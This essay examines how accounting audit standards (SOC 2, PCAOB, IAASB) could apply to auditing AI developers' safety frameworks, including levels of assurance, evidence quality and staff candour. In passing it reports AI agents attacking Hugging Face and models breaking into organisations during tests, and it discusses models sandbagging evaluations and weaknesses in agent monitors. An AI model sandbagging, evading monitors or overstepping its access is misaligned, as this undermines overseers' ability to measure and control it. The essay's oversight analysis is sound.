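Even a Type I report on an AI developer would take considerable time and effort, because the design of a filter is hard to judge without experts who attack it. A Type II report would add a lot of work, but much of it would be checking records, which auditors already know how to do.

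### How long the period should be

Three months may be long enough to test a filter that operates all day, but it is too short to test a check that happens only before a release. If a developer releases two models a year at random times, about 61% of three-month periods will contain no release, compared with about 14% of twelve-month periods. A year is therefore a sensible minimum. Homewood and colleagues also suggest a review every twelve months in all but the most minimal of their three approaches.

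Even a year may be too short to test some controls. A promise to halt development at a red line may never be triggered, and a developer that has paused its releases, as Anthropic has, may have no release checks to examine. SOC 2 auditors have the same difficulty with plans for responding to a security breach. If no breach occurs, they can state that they could not test whether the plan operates effectively.

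An examiner of a safety framework should likewise state when her opinion does not cover the promise to halt, and should do so next to the opinion rather than deep in a list of tests. Otherwise readers may think that a favourable opinion based mainly on filters and access logs also covers that promise. She could also run a drill, for instance by giving the responsible managers a mock evaluation result above the threshold. This would show whether they know the procedure, but not whether they would follow it if that meant giving up a real launch.

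A yearly report can also go out of date quickly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of AI developers and warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For example, an opinion on a filter might lapse when the developer replaces the filter. They would keep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, and add a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

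### Developers' security audits and catastrophic risk

AI developers already use outside auditors for information security. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard, and that OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls. A SOC 2 report on a developer would be harder for the public to use than a certificate, because it would be restricted to the company and to parties who know enough about the system, such as customers, business partners and regulators. Most people therefore couldn't check which products and computers the auditor examined.

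Even a flawless SOC 2 report would reveal little about catastrophic risk. The auditor considers whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments to customers and its system requirements. Suppose a model correctly answers a customer's question about how to make a pathogen. If the service was available, processed the request accurately, kept intruders out and kept the conversation private, the developer may have satisfied all five SOC 2 categories while giving someone dangerous help. An examination of a developer's commercial products also might not cover internal research, such as the internal test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

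A SOC 2 report is more relevant to model theft, since controls over passwords and access rights make theft harder. But the report is evidence of protection against theft only if the examination covered the computers that store the model, not just the product customers use. Even then, controls that are adequate for business records might not stop a foreign intelligence service.

### What a company can leave out

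A company can largely choose what its SOC 2 report covers. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria*, the examination can cover a whole organisation, one division, one function or a single type of information. An AI developer could commission a report on its public chatbot that left out contractors, its own staff and models still under test. The auditor's opinion might be correct about the chatbot, but a hurried reader might take it as a verdict on the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the company as a whole, partly because a model can cause harm without being released.

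Subcontractors can also fall outside the examination. The "inclusive" method covers a subcontractor's controls in the description, while the "carve-out" method omits them. Outside partners built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations. An examination that carved out those partners would have covered only one side of the misunderstanding about internet access.

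Some controls work only if the customer carries out certain duties. The storage company may need the wholesaler to tell it which of the wholesaler's employees have left. If nobody at the wholesaler reads the part of the SOC 2 report that lists this duty, former employees' accounts will stay open, even though the storage company's auditor made no mistake. Similarly, an AI developer might rely on a business customer to check its users' identities. An examiner should then find out whether customers do so, because the people a misused model might harm have no contract with either company.

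The AICPA's broader cybersecurity examination avoids some of these problems. Management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that third parties perform, and the report is suitable for general readers. However, its scope can be narrow, and the standard report does not list the auditor's tests. A report on a safety framework could make management responsible for third parties' controls, as this examination does, and list the auditor's tests, as a Type II report does. The public version could omit details that would help an attacker.

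Type II reports can also leave gaps in time. If one period ends in June and the next begins in October, no auditor has tested how the controls worked in between. A company that knows the dates could save a risky change for the gap. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises customers to ask how old the testing is and what the company has changed since. For AI safeguards, it would be better for each period to begin the day after the previous one ends.

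### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that the auditor did the tests. In March 2026, an anonymous critic accused Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations, of producing fake reports that audit firms then signed. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) identifies the critic, who writes as DeepDelver, as a former client.

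The accusations rest largely on several hundred leaked reports, many of them drafts. In an email to clients, Delve's chief executive acknowledged that a document with links to draft reports had become public through human error, but denied that the reports were fraudulent. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) searched 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same awkward sentence about device security in 493 of them. This is fairly weak evidence, since companies with similar systems may well start from the same template.

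The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found identical tests and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports. Each report said that four controls could not be tested because the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers. If each client had even a 2% chance of losing a customer during its audit period, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be about 0.5%, even though small companies do sometimes have quiet quarters.

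Some drafts also contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its company. DeepDelver compared drafts with final versions from several clients and reports that the text was the same apart from a digital signature, which would mean the final conclusions were written before anyone could have examined the company.

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies faking reports or evidence. It says it gives customers a draft to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It also says that the auditors provide the templates, and that overlap is normal because many companies adopt the same controls. This reasonably explains identical lists of controls, but not identical results, unless the auditors replaced those results in the final versions, which DeepDelver disputes. The audit firms' working papers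 could settle much of this, because they should show what each auditor tested and when.

According to The Tech, Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" on 3 April, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator removed the company from its directory after the posts appeared. Delve has offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. The Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting adds that Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and that its chief executive admitted the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. The chief executive admitted poor quality but not fraud, and the accusation of fraud remains contested. Mondaq suspects that such practices are not the norm but sees no way to tell how common they are.

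If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies had correctly formatted reports based on little or no testing. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that liability may fall on the companies that relied on the reports. AI developers could have similar reasons to prefer a fast and undemanding examiner, especially if they choose and pay the examiner themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want a nonprofit body that can withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects audits of public companies but not SOC 2 examinations.

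## Audit evidence and developers' self-reports

An examiner of AI safeguards who only recorded what the developer told her could produce a report as empty as those described in the allegations against Delve. Auditors of company accounts have rules against this. In paragraph .50 of AS 2201, the PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce.

Inquiry, in which the auditor asks the person who approves payments whether she reads every invoice, produces the least evidence. Observation is somewhat better, because the auditor watches the approver work. In an inspection, the auditor checks past invoices for signatures and for notes on the ones the approver refused. Reperformance produces the most evidence, because the auditor takes a batch of invoices, orders and delivery records, decides for herself which payments to approve, and compares her decisions with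 the approver's. This can expose an approver who signs everything unread. Her signatures will look perfect, but she will have approved some invoices that don't match the orders or delivery records.

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, notes that observation is also limited, because it covers only the moment when the auditor is watching and people may work differently because she is there.

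### Which evidence auditors trust

Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence she gets through someone else, and original documents are more reliable than copies. If the wholesaler's auditor wants to know what the company owes a supplier, a statement the supplier sends straight to her is better than a copy from the finance department. Collecting more of the same type of evidence doesn't make up for its poor quality, so if one manager gives an assurance, nine more managers repeating it add little.

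Auditors still have to use a lot of information that the company produced. The PCAOB requires them to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over it, and to consider whether it is detailed enough. Suppose an AI developer gives an examiner 40 transcripts from its tests for biological capabilities. She can check accuracy by scoring some of the transcripts again. To check completeness, she needs another record, such as the log of jobs on the developer's computers, because she can't tell from the transcripts alone whether any are missing. If the log lists 55 test runs, she needs to find out what happened in the other 15.

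Incomplete records need not involve any dishonesty, as the incident that Anthropic's first search missed shows.

A newer rule covers electronic information that a company receives from an outside source and gives to its auditor, such as a bank's data file. According to the PCAOB (2025), it applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it. They must also test either whether the company changed it or the controls that would prevent changes. An examiner who receives an outside evaluator's results from the developer has the same problem, since the developer could have changed them. The easiest solution is to ask the evaluator for the results directly.

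The auditor also obtains a letter in which management takes responsibility for the controls and states that it has disclosed every deficiency it found. The letter must describe any fraud involving senior managers, however small. If management refuses to provide the letter, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion, and consider whether she can rely on anything else management has told her. The letter is only management's word, so it can't replace a test. For AI, its main use would be to make named managers state that they have disclosed every known failure to follow the framework, which would make it hard for them to claim later that nobody had asked.

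Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the auditor should assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest.

### Ranking the evidence on AI developers

Homewood and colleagues sort the sources a reviewer could use into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and public statements, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts its policies into effect. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and meetings, show how people carry out the procedures day to day. Technical sources come from the models and the systems around them.

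The table ranks eight kinds of evidence for judging adherence, roughly from weakest to strongest. Homewood and colleagues do not list all eight, so the table puts some of them in the closest matching tier.

| Evidence | Closest test in the PCAOB's order | Tier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text | None, because it only states the rule | Structural | It contains promises, and no record of conduct |
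| Survey answers | Inquiry | Structural | The company decides who answers and how fully |
| System cards | Inspection in form, inquiry in substance | Structural | The company chooses what to include |
| Risk reports | Inspection in form, inquiry in substance | Structural if public, procedural if internal | Readers can check the reasoning but not the records behind it |
| Staff interviews | Inquiry | Operational | Staff may not know, or may be afraid to say |
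| Decision logs | Inspection | Procedural | Staff may have left out entries or written them later |
| Outside evaluations | Inspection of an outside source's report | Technical | The developer controls access |
| Evaluations rerun by the examiner | Reperformance | Technical | A rerun repeats any flaw in the test |

A system card or risk report is an account that the company writes after the fact for publication, so reading one is more like hearing a long, careful answer to a question than like inspection. An auditor who inspects an approved invoice is looking at something the control produced as it operated. Staff interviews rank slightly higher in the table because the examiner hears the answers directly, can ask follow-up questions, and can compare what several people tell her.

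A company's report becomes more useful when outsiders review it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly in part of its February 2026 risk report, whether the analysis supports the main claims, and whether METR agrees with those claims. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of the August report. Such reviews can reveal a bad argument, but testing whether the underlying data are accurate and complete is a separate job. In its review of the February report, METR noted that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave out certain non-public evidence.

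### How independent an outside evaluation is

An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. AS 1105 covers a similar case, in which the company being audited hires a specialist, for instance to value a mine. The auditor has to consider how much the company could influence the specialist's judgement. The greater that influence, the more persuasive the evidence the auditor needs about the specialist's work.

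Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about such influence. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks unpaid inside OpenAI, starting in early December 2026, to review the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. The unredacted findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

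If a company restricts the scope of a financial audit, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. Applying that rule here would probably be a mistake, because the public would then learn nothing from the assessment. But the published report is weaker evidence than the committee's copy. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so results on internal models may be among the most important.

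Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, similarly argues that the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. He nevertheless calls the assessors credible partners doing valuable work.

A short statement about redactions can help readers judge a report. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assures readers that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Without this assurance, readers could not tell a harmless redaction from one that changed the result.

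### What rerunning an evaluation can show

Reperformance is the best test of whether staff carried out an evaluation properly. But AI models often give different answers to the same question, so a faithful rerun may not match the original. If a model has an independent 60% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is about 7 percentage points, and a 10-point gap between two runs would be unremarkable. The examiner should therefore decide before the rerun how large a difference would concern her. She also needs the same version of the model, and the same techniques for bringing out its abilities, that the developer used.

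A close match would show that the developer reported the result fairly, but not that the evaluation measures the danger. A model could sandbag both times, in which case the examiner would reproduce a misleading score. Reperformance is therefore much stronger evidence about operation than about design. To assess design, the examiner needs different tests, or people who try to defeat the safeguard. In October 2026, for example, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

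An examiner may learn the most about what can go wrong by picking the most suspicious transcripts, but under AS 1105 she can't project those results onto the rest. To estimate how often a safeguard fails, she needs a random sample or an automated check of every case.

### Where the two orders disagree

Homewood and colleagues' tiers, like the PCAOB's ranking, put public statements near the bottom and the examiner's own tests near the top. Their minimalist approach uses only structural sources, which they expect to give limited assurance of actual compliance, while their comprehensive approach uses all four tiers.

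Interviews rank differently in the two orders. Homewood and colleagues put interviews with executives in the structural tier, those with the people who run a process in the procedural tier, and those with ordinary staff in the operational tier. Auditors class all of these as inquiry. An approval email would therefore rank below an engineer's recollection in the tiers but above it in the PCAOB's order.

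Each order suits a different task. The email is better proof that an officer approved a release on 3 May. But only a person is likely to tell the examiner that the officer approved it before the results arrived, or that everyone knew the launch date wouldn't move. Homewood and colleagues value operational sources because those sources reveal this kind of undocumented knowledge. An examiner should use interviews to learn where to look, then look for records that confirm or contradict what she heard.

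They also differ on evaluation results. The tiers group a developer's own results with tests that the reviewer runs, because both come from the technical systems. An auditor would separate the two, because the developer's results are company-produced information, which she would have to test before relying on it.

Homewood and colleagues also rate how confidential each source is, and most of the technical ones are highly confidential. Access to a released model is an exception, because anyone can buy it. Outsiders can therefore run strong tests of whether a public chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but they can't test what the developer did before release or how it uses models it never releases.

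### Why a breach is easier to prove than compliance

The evidence an examiner needs also depends on what she wants to conclude. Under a note to paragraph .47 of AS 2201, failure generally takes less evidence to establish than success, as with the unapproved payments. This is partly because a single untested release breaks a promise to test every model before release, while showing that the developer kept the promise requires evidence about every model.

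Outsiders with only public material can often establish a breach but rarely compliance. When Anthropic admitted that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late, any reader could conclude that it had missed a deadline. Such an admission is also more believable than a company's praise for its own safeguards, because people seldom invent their own faults. But readers could not tell from the document containing this admission whether Anthropic had met all its other requirements.

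Suppose a safety framework contains 20 commitments, and outsiders can check eight of them and find that the developer kept all eight. A developer that broke one of the 20 at random would have a 60% chance of passing this check, and one that broke two would have a 35% chance. The true chance of missing a breach is probably higher, because a developer has more reason to keep the commitments that outsiders can check. A rater who finds no breach in public material should therefore report that finding, and not award a high grade for adherence.

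Proving a breach can still be hard when the wording is ambiguous, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, or when the records may be private, as with OpenAI's missing risk ratings. One proven breach also doesn't show that the whole control is ineffective.

### What an internal audit team could supply

Checking all 20 commitments every year would be a lot of work for an outsider, but under paragraphs .16 to .19 of AS 2201, auditors may use work already done by a company's internal auditors, its other staff, and third parties working under the direction of management or the audit committee. How much they can use depends on how competent and objective those people are. Auditors should not use the work of anyone who rates low on either, even if that person rates high on the other.

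AI developers may find it hard to staff internal audits with people who are both competent and impartial. The people who know most about an evaluation are often those who built it, and they may struggle to judge it impartially. An internal auditor with an accounting background could be impartial but unable to tell whether the evaluators got the best performance out of the model. A team with both auditing and evaluation skills that reported to a board committee, instead of to the executives who decide on releases, would have a better chance of being both.

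Such a team could keep a complete list of models, evaluations and the channels through which people use the models, so that outside examiners could check records against it. It could also test routine controls throughout the year, for example by checking that filters are on and that evaluations happened on time. A team that checked every channel each quarter would have had at least three chances to notice the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that a developer complete an internal review before the outside examiners arrive, so that it can fix problems beforehand.

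The examiner would then repeat a sample of the team's tests and, if the results agreed, rely on the rest. But the greater the risk attached to a control, the more of the work she needs to do herself. For example, she might accept the team's check of training records but should examine the decision to release a dangerous model herself.

A grader should also read the internal audit team's reports for problems the team found. The PCAOB tells auditors to review the reports that internal auditors issued during the year and to evaluate any control deficiencies identified in them. Such reports would be particularly useful at an AI developer, because a company's record of a fault, made before any outsider asked about it, is good evidence that the fault existed.

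### Will employees speak freely?

Much of what an examiner needs to know is never written down, so she depends on employees who are willing to tell her. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons why employees might be unwilling. They may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, think that speaking up will change nothing, or want to keep earning high pay. They may also worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or giving evidence that someone could use against the company in court.

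When staff don't mention a problem in interviews, it is hard to tell whether there is no problem or they are afraid to report it. Suppose many people at a developer know that the company skipped an evaluation, and an examiner interviews five of them. If each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, she will hear about it about 83% of the time. If fear cuts that chance to 10%, she will hear about it only 41% of the time. In practice, people at the same company may all stay silent for the same reason, which would make her even less likely to hear about it.

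The issue became public when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In posts that appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking secrets. He denied leaking anything. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the stated reason for firing Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her this access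 for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She also said that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told NPR that the three fired researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

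Later that month, a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gave more details. OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking to the press, which Greenblatt denies. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak described disappearing messages as basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

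This evidence does not establish why OpenAI fired them. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI says it generally keeps such matters private. A company that lets outsiders into its offices needs to protect its secrets, and a researcher who is an inconvenient critic can also break a sensible rule.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its employees could become less candid. As Understanding AI argues, a company that had retaliated against critics would have strong reasons to deny it, so a denial can't reassure the remaining employees much. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns and to talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute and was reporting what others had told him, so his account gives an examiner reason to be cautious but is weak evidence of how many employees feel that way.

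Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. Later events count against this. In October, OpenAI announced that researchers from METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although, according to Hindustan Times, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. But assessors can work inside a company and still find that employees don't want to talk to them.

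Korbak wants developers to specify how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic did part of this in October, when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. Rules like these let employees answer most questions without guessing which answers could get them fired, and the company can still protect its most valuable secrets.

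The examiner can also choose whom to interview, instead of accepting the people the developer offers, and interview enough people that managers can't easily trace a remark to one person. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous reporting systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also warn that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. Employees may speak more freely where their employer can't read what they write, but an examiner can't inspect a message that has disappeared. One solution would be for the examiner to run the channel and keep the record herself, under terms the developer has approved in writing.

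## Levels of assurance: how much an examiner's conclusion is worth

After gathering evidence, an examiner has to tell readers how far they can rely on her conclusion. Accountants do this partly through wording. A strong conclusion about the wholesaler's payment controls would begin "in our opinion, the controls were effective". A weaker one would be "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the controls were ineffective", which an examiner could truthfully write even if she had barely looked.

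### Reasonable and limited assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers examinations of things other than past accounts, such as a company's controls or emissions. It defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the examiner reduces the risk of approving a false claim to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion on whether the claim is materially correct. For limited assurance, she accepts a higher risk and reports only whether she found anything that makes her believe the claim is materially wrong. In the US, the AICPA's standards call the first kind of work an examination and the second a review. SOC 2 reports come from examinations, and audits of internal control under AS 2201 also aim at reasonable assurance.

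For limited assurance, the examiner might check ten payments instead of 59, and rely more on asking staff and comparing totals. But if she finds something suspicious, she has to keep investigating until she can tell whether the claim is materially wrong. Her report must summarise her work and warn readers that they are getting substantially less assurance than a fuller engagement would provide.

The IAASB considers the level of assurance hard to quantify, but a simple model shows why it matters. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a probability *w* that a developer's safeguards have a material weakness. The examiner would find such a weakness with probability *d*, and never reports one that doesn't exist. After a favourable report, the probability of a weakness is

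$$\frac{w(1-d)}{1-wd}$$

An examination that finds no weakness lowers the reader's initial probability that one exists, *w*, by an amount that depends on how thorough it was. If *w* is 50%, a light review that would find 30% of weaknesses lowers the probability only to about 41%, while a thorough examination that would find 90% lowers it to about 9%. The initial probability also matters, because if *w* is 80%, even the thorough examination leaves a 29% chance of a weakness.

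Even limited assurance has to be meaningful, which the IAASB defines as increasing readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. The worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion, the more assurance readers need, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. A claim that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen is a good candidate for reasonable assurance.

Even reasonable assurance has limits. An audit of internal control is designed to find material weaknesses, so the PCAOB forbids auditors to report that they noted no lesser deficiencies. The auditor's report must also warn that its conclusion may not hold in the future, because conditions may change and people may stop following the rules.

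### Reporting findings without a conclusion

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on specific tests, and the accountant reports what she found without drawing a conclusion. For example, she might compare the release dates of six models with the dates of their evaluation reports and find that the report came first in five cases. Readers decide for themselves what this means. The IAASB does not count such work as assurance.

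This could suit AI safety frameworks, because an examiner can check dates and settings even where nobody agrees on an acceptable level of risk. But the developer may propose only tests it expects to pass. A reader who sees an accounting firm's name on the cover may also assume the firm approved the safeguards.

### Opinions and disclaimers

An examiner who does draw a conclusion has four options. The examples below concern a promise to evaluate every model before release.

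| Conclusion | When the examiner gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | She has enough evidence and found nothing materially wrong | The developer kept the promise |
| Qualified | There is a material fault or gap in the evidence, but its effects are contained | The developer kept the promise, except for one model that only contractors used |
| Adverse | The claim is wrong in a way that is both material and pervasive | The developer did not keep the promise |
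| Disclaimer | Missing evidence could have material and pervasive effects | The examiner gives no opinion, because the developer withheld its logs |

For internal control, the PCAOB does not allow the "except for" in the second row. One material weakness leads to an adverse opinion, and under paragraph .74 of AS 2201, the auditor must disclaim an opinion or withdraw if there is any restriction on the scope of her work. If she disclaims, she must give her reasons but must not list the tests she performed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. She must still describe any material weakness she has found, so a company can't keep a known weakness out of her report by cutting off her access.

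The IAASB's rules are more flexible. An examiner who lacks some evidence may give a qualified conclusion or agree from the start to examine something narrower, such as public models only. If she narrows the scope, she should consider whether the company is leaving out more important activities that have worse results. If she expects restrictions on her work to force a disclaimer, she should not accept it as an assurance engagement.

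The examiner also can't respond to unavailable evidence by switching from reasonable to limited assurance. Limited assurance is for claims that she could examine thoroughly but has agreed to examine less thoroughly. If nobody can measure whether a framework keeps risk acceptable, wording the conclusion more weakly doesn't solve the problem.

### Good assurance about bad safeguards

The level of assurance describes how reliable the examiner's conclusion is, not how well the controls work. If she spends a year examining a developer and finds that its filter does nothing, readers can be highly confident that the filter is useless. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about AI audits, though most of their examples are favourable because they expect developers to have a chance to fix faults before publication. These fixes are good for safety, but the examiner should list them so that readers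 know what the safeguards were like before she arrived.

Alaga and colleagues use the word differently. Their rubric treats assurance as a quality of the framework itself, with two criteria and five indicators:

- **Transparency:** the commitments are clear, the framework is comprehensive enough for a third party to implement it independently, and the company gives its reasons for important choices.
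- **External scrutiny:** independent experts review whether the framework would be effective, both during drafting and after each update, and third parties regularly audit whether the company has implemented it.

Expert review checks a framework's design, while implementation audits check its operation. To grade external scrutiny, graders look for explicit commitments in the framework, so a developer could earn a good grade by promising audits before any auditor has reported findings.

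One objection to grading assurance alongside effectiveness and adherence is that outsiders can thoroughly verify a terrible framework. A developer might state clearly that it will release every model whatever the evaluations show, explain why, and invite auditors to confirm each year that it does so. It would deserve an A for assurance and an F for effectiveness. Another developer might have excellent safeguards and tell nobody about them. If a grader multiplied the scores for the three categories, this second developer could end up close to zero, which might fairly reflect how much outsiders should trust it but not how dangerous its models are.

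On the other hand, the research on employees who expect an audit suggests that openness may improve conduct. A company that has to explain why it chose a threshold may notice that it has no good reason. Alaga and colleagues add that even a company trying its hardest may have blind spots that outsiders could find. They also point out that two people can read an imprecise commitment differently, which presumably applies to employees as much as to graders.

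The second argument is a good reason to encourage openness, but it doesn't require a third grade of equal standing. If audits make staff more careful, a grader can count this as evidence of expected adherence. Crediting it under assurance as well would count it twice. It would be clearer to grade effectiveness and adherence, and to state beside each grade how much assurance supports it. The IAASB allows an examiner to give separate conclusions at different levels in one report. For example, she might give reasonable assurance that a developer ran its evaluations on time, but only limited assurance that its filter blocks a fixed set of dangerous requests.

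### Four levels for AI audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can provide. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume significant investment soon after publication.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
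| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and written statements | Auditors' own tests for dangerous capabilities; brief attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Rerunning a sample of evaluations; looking for sandbagging; checking that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
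| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; short-notice access to sites and staff | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; testing hardware for tampering | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

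At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on the company's own statements. They can find dangerous capabilities that appear under standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But they are likely to miss capabilities that take more skill to bring out, systems the company doesn't mention, and staff who don't follow the documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, wording close to an accountant's "nothing came to our attention".

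AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect negligence and selective reporting of good results, and might conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. They still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must fund the audit. Auditors at this level could detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but perhaps not a scheme that compromised their monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand even well-funded attempts to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, but they describe it as infeasible today.

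The lower two levels are therefore unlikely to detect deliberate deception, so a favourable report at either level should reassure readers much more about carelessness than about lying. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer's safeguards are sound, a 20% chance that they have a weakness through honest error, and a 10% chance that the company is hiding one. Suppose also that the auditors would find 90% of honest weaknesses but only 10% of hidden ones. After a favourable report, the chance of an honest weakness falls to about 2.5%, while the chance of a hidden one rises slightly, to about 11%.

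"Moderate" assurance is also weaker in this respect than the reasonable assurance of a financial audit, which covers material misstatement "whether due to error or fraud", according to the PCAOB's model report.

An audit's conclusion is also limited by its scope. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about what they examined but wrong about the company, perhaps because they examined the best-behaved of many models or because the company replaced a filter after they left. For example, an AAL-1 audit of one of OpenAI's public models in June 2026 would probably not have covered the internal evaluations from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An AAL-2 audit would have had a better chance, since it includes records of earlier incidents and interviews across departments. Staff had noticed the agents' messages in late May, but the auditors would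 still have needed to ask the right team.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. AAL-1 is a sensible start, because a few weeks of outside testing is better than none, but a developer should not present an AAL-1 report as proof that its safeguards against catastrophe work.

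According to Brundage and colleagues, some recent assessments had already reached AAL-1 by January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likewise compares the first level to existing outside evaluations. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute, which launched alongside the proposal, plans pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor. It is unclear whether anyone has since completed an audit claiming one of the four levels. Transluce's pilot would be hard to place because its six-week length fits AAL-1, but working inside the company is more typical of AAL-2. If auditors start to claim levels, they should state which requirements they met, since a developer could otherwise advertise the higher level.

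### Could an auditor accept this promise?

Before taking on an assurance engagement, an examiner has to decide whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB has five tests: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. An early commitment by OpenAI shows how they apply. As Alaga and colleagues summarise it, the 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework, since revised, required mitigations to bring the risk from any deployed model with capabilities above "Medium" back down to "Medium". Suppose OpenAI had asked an auditor for an opinion on whether it had kept this commitment.

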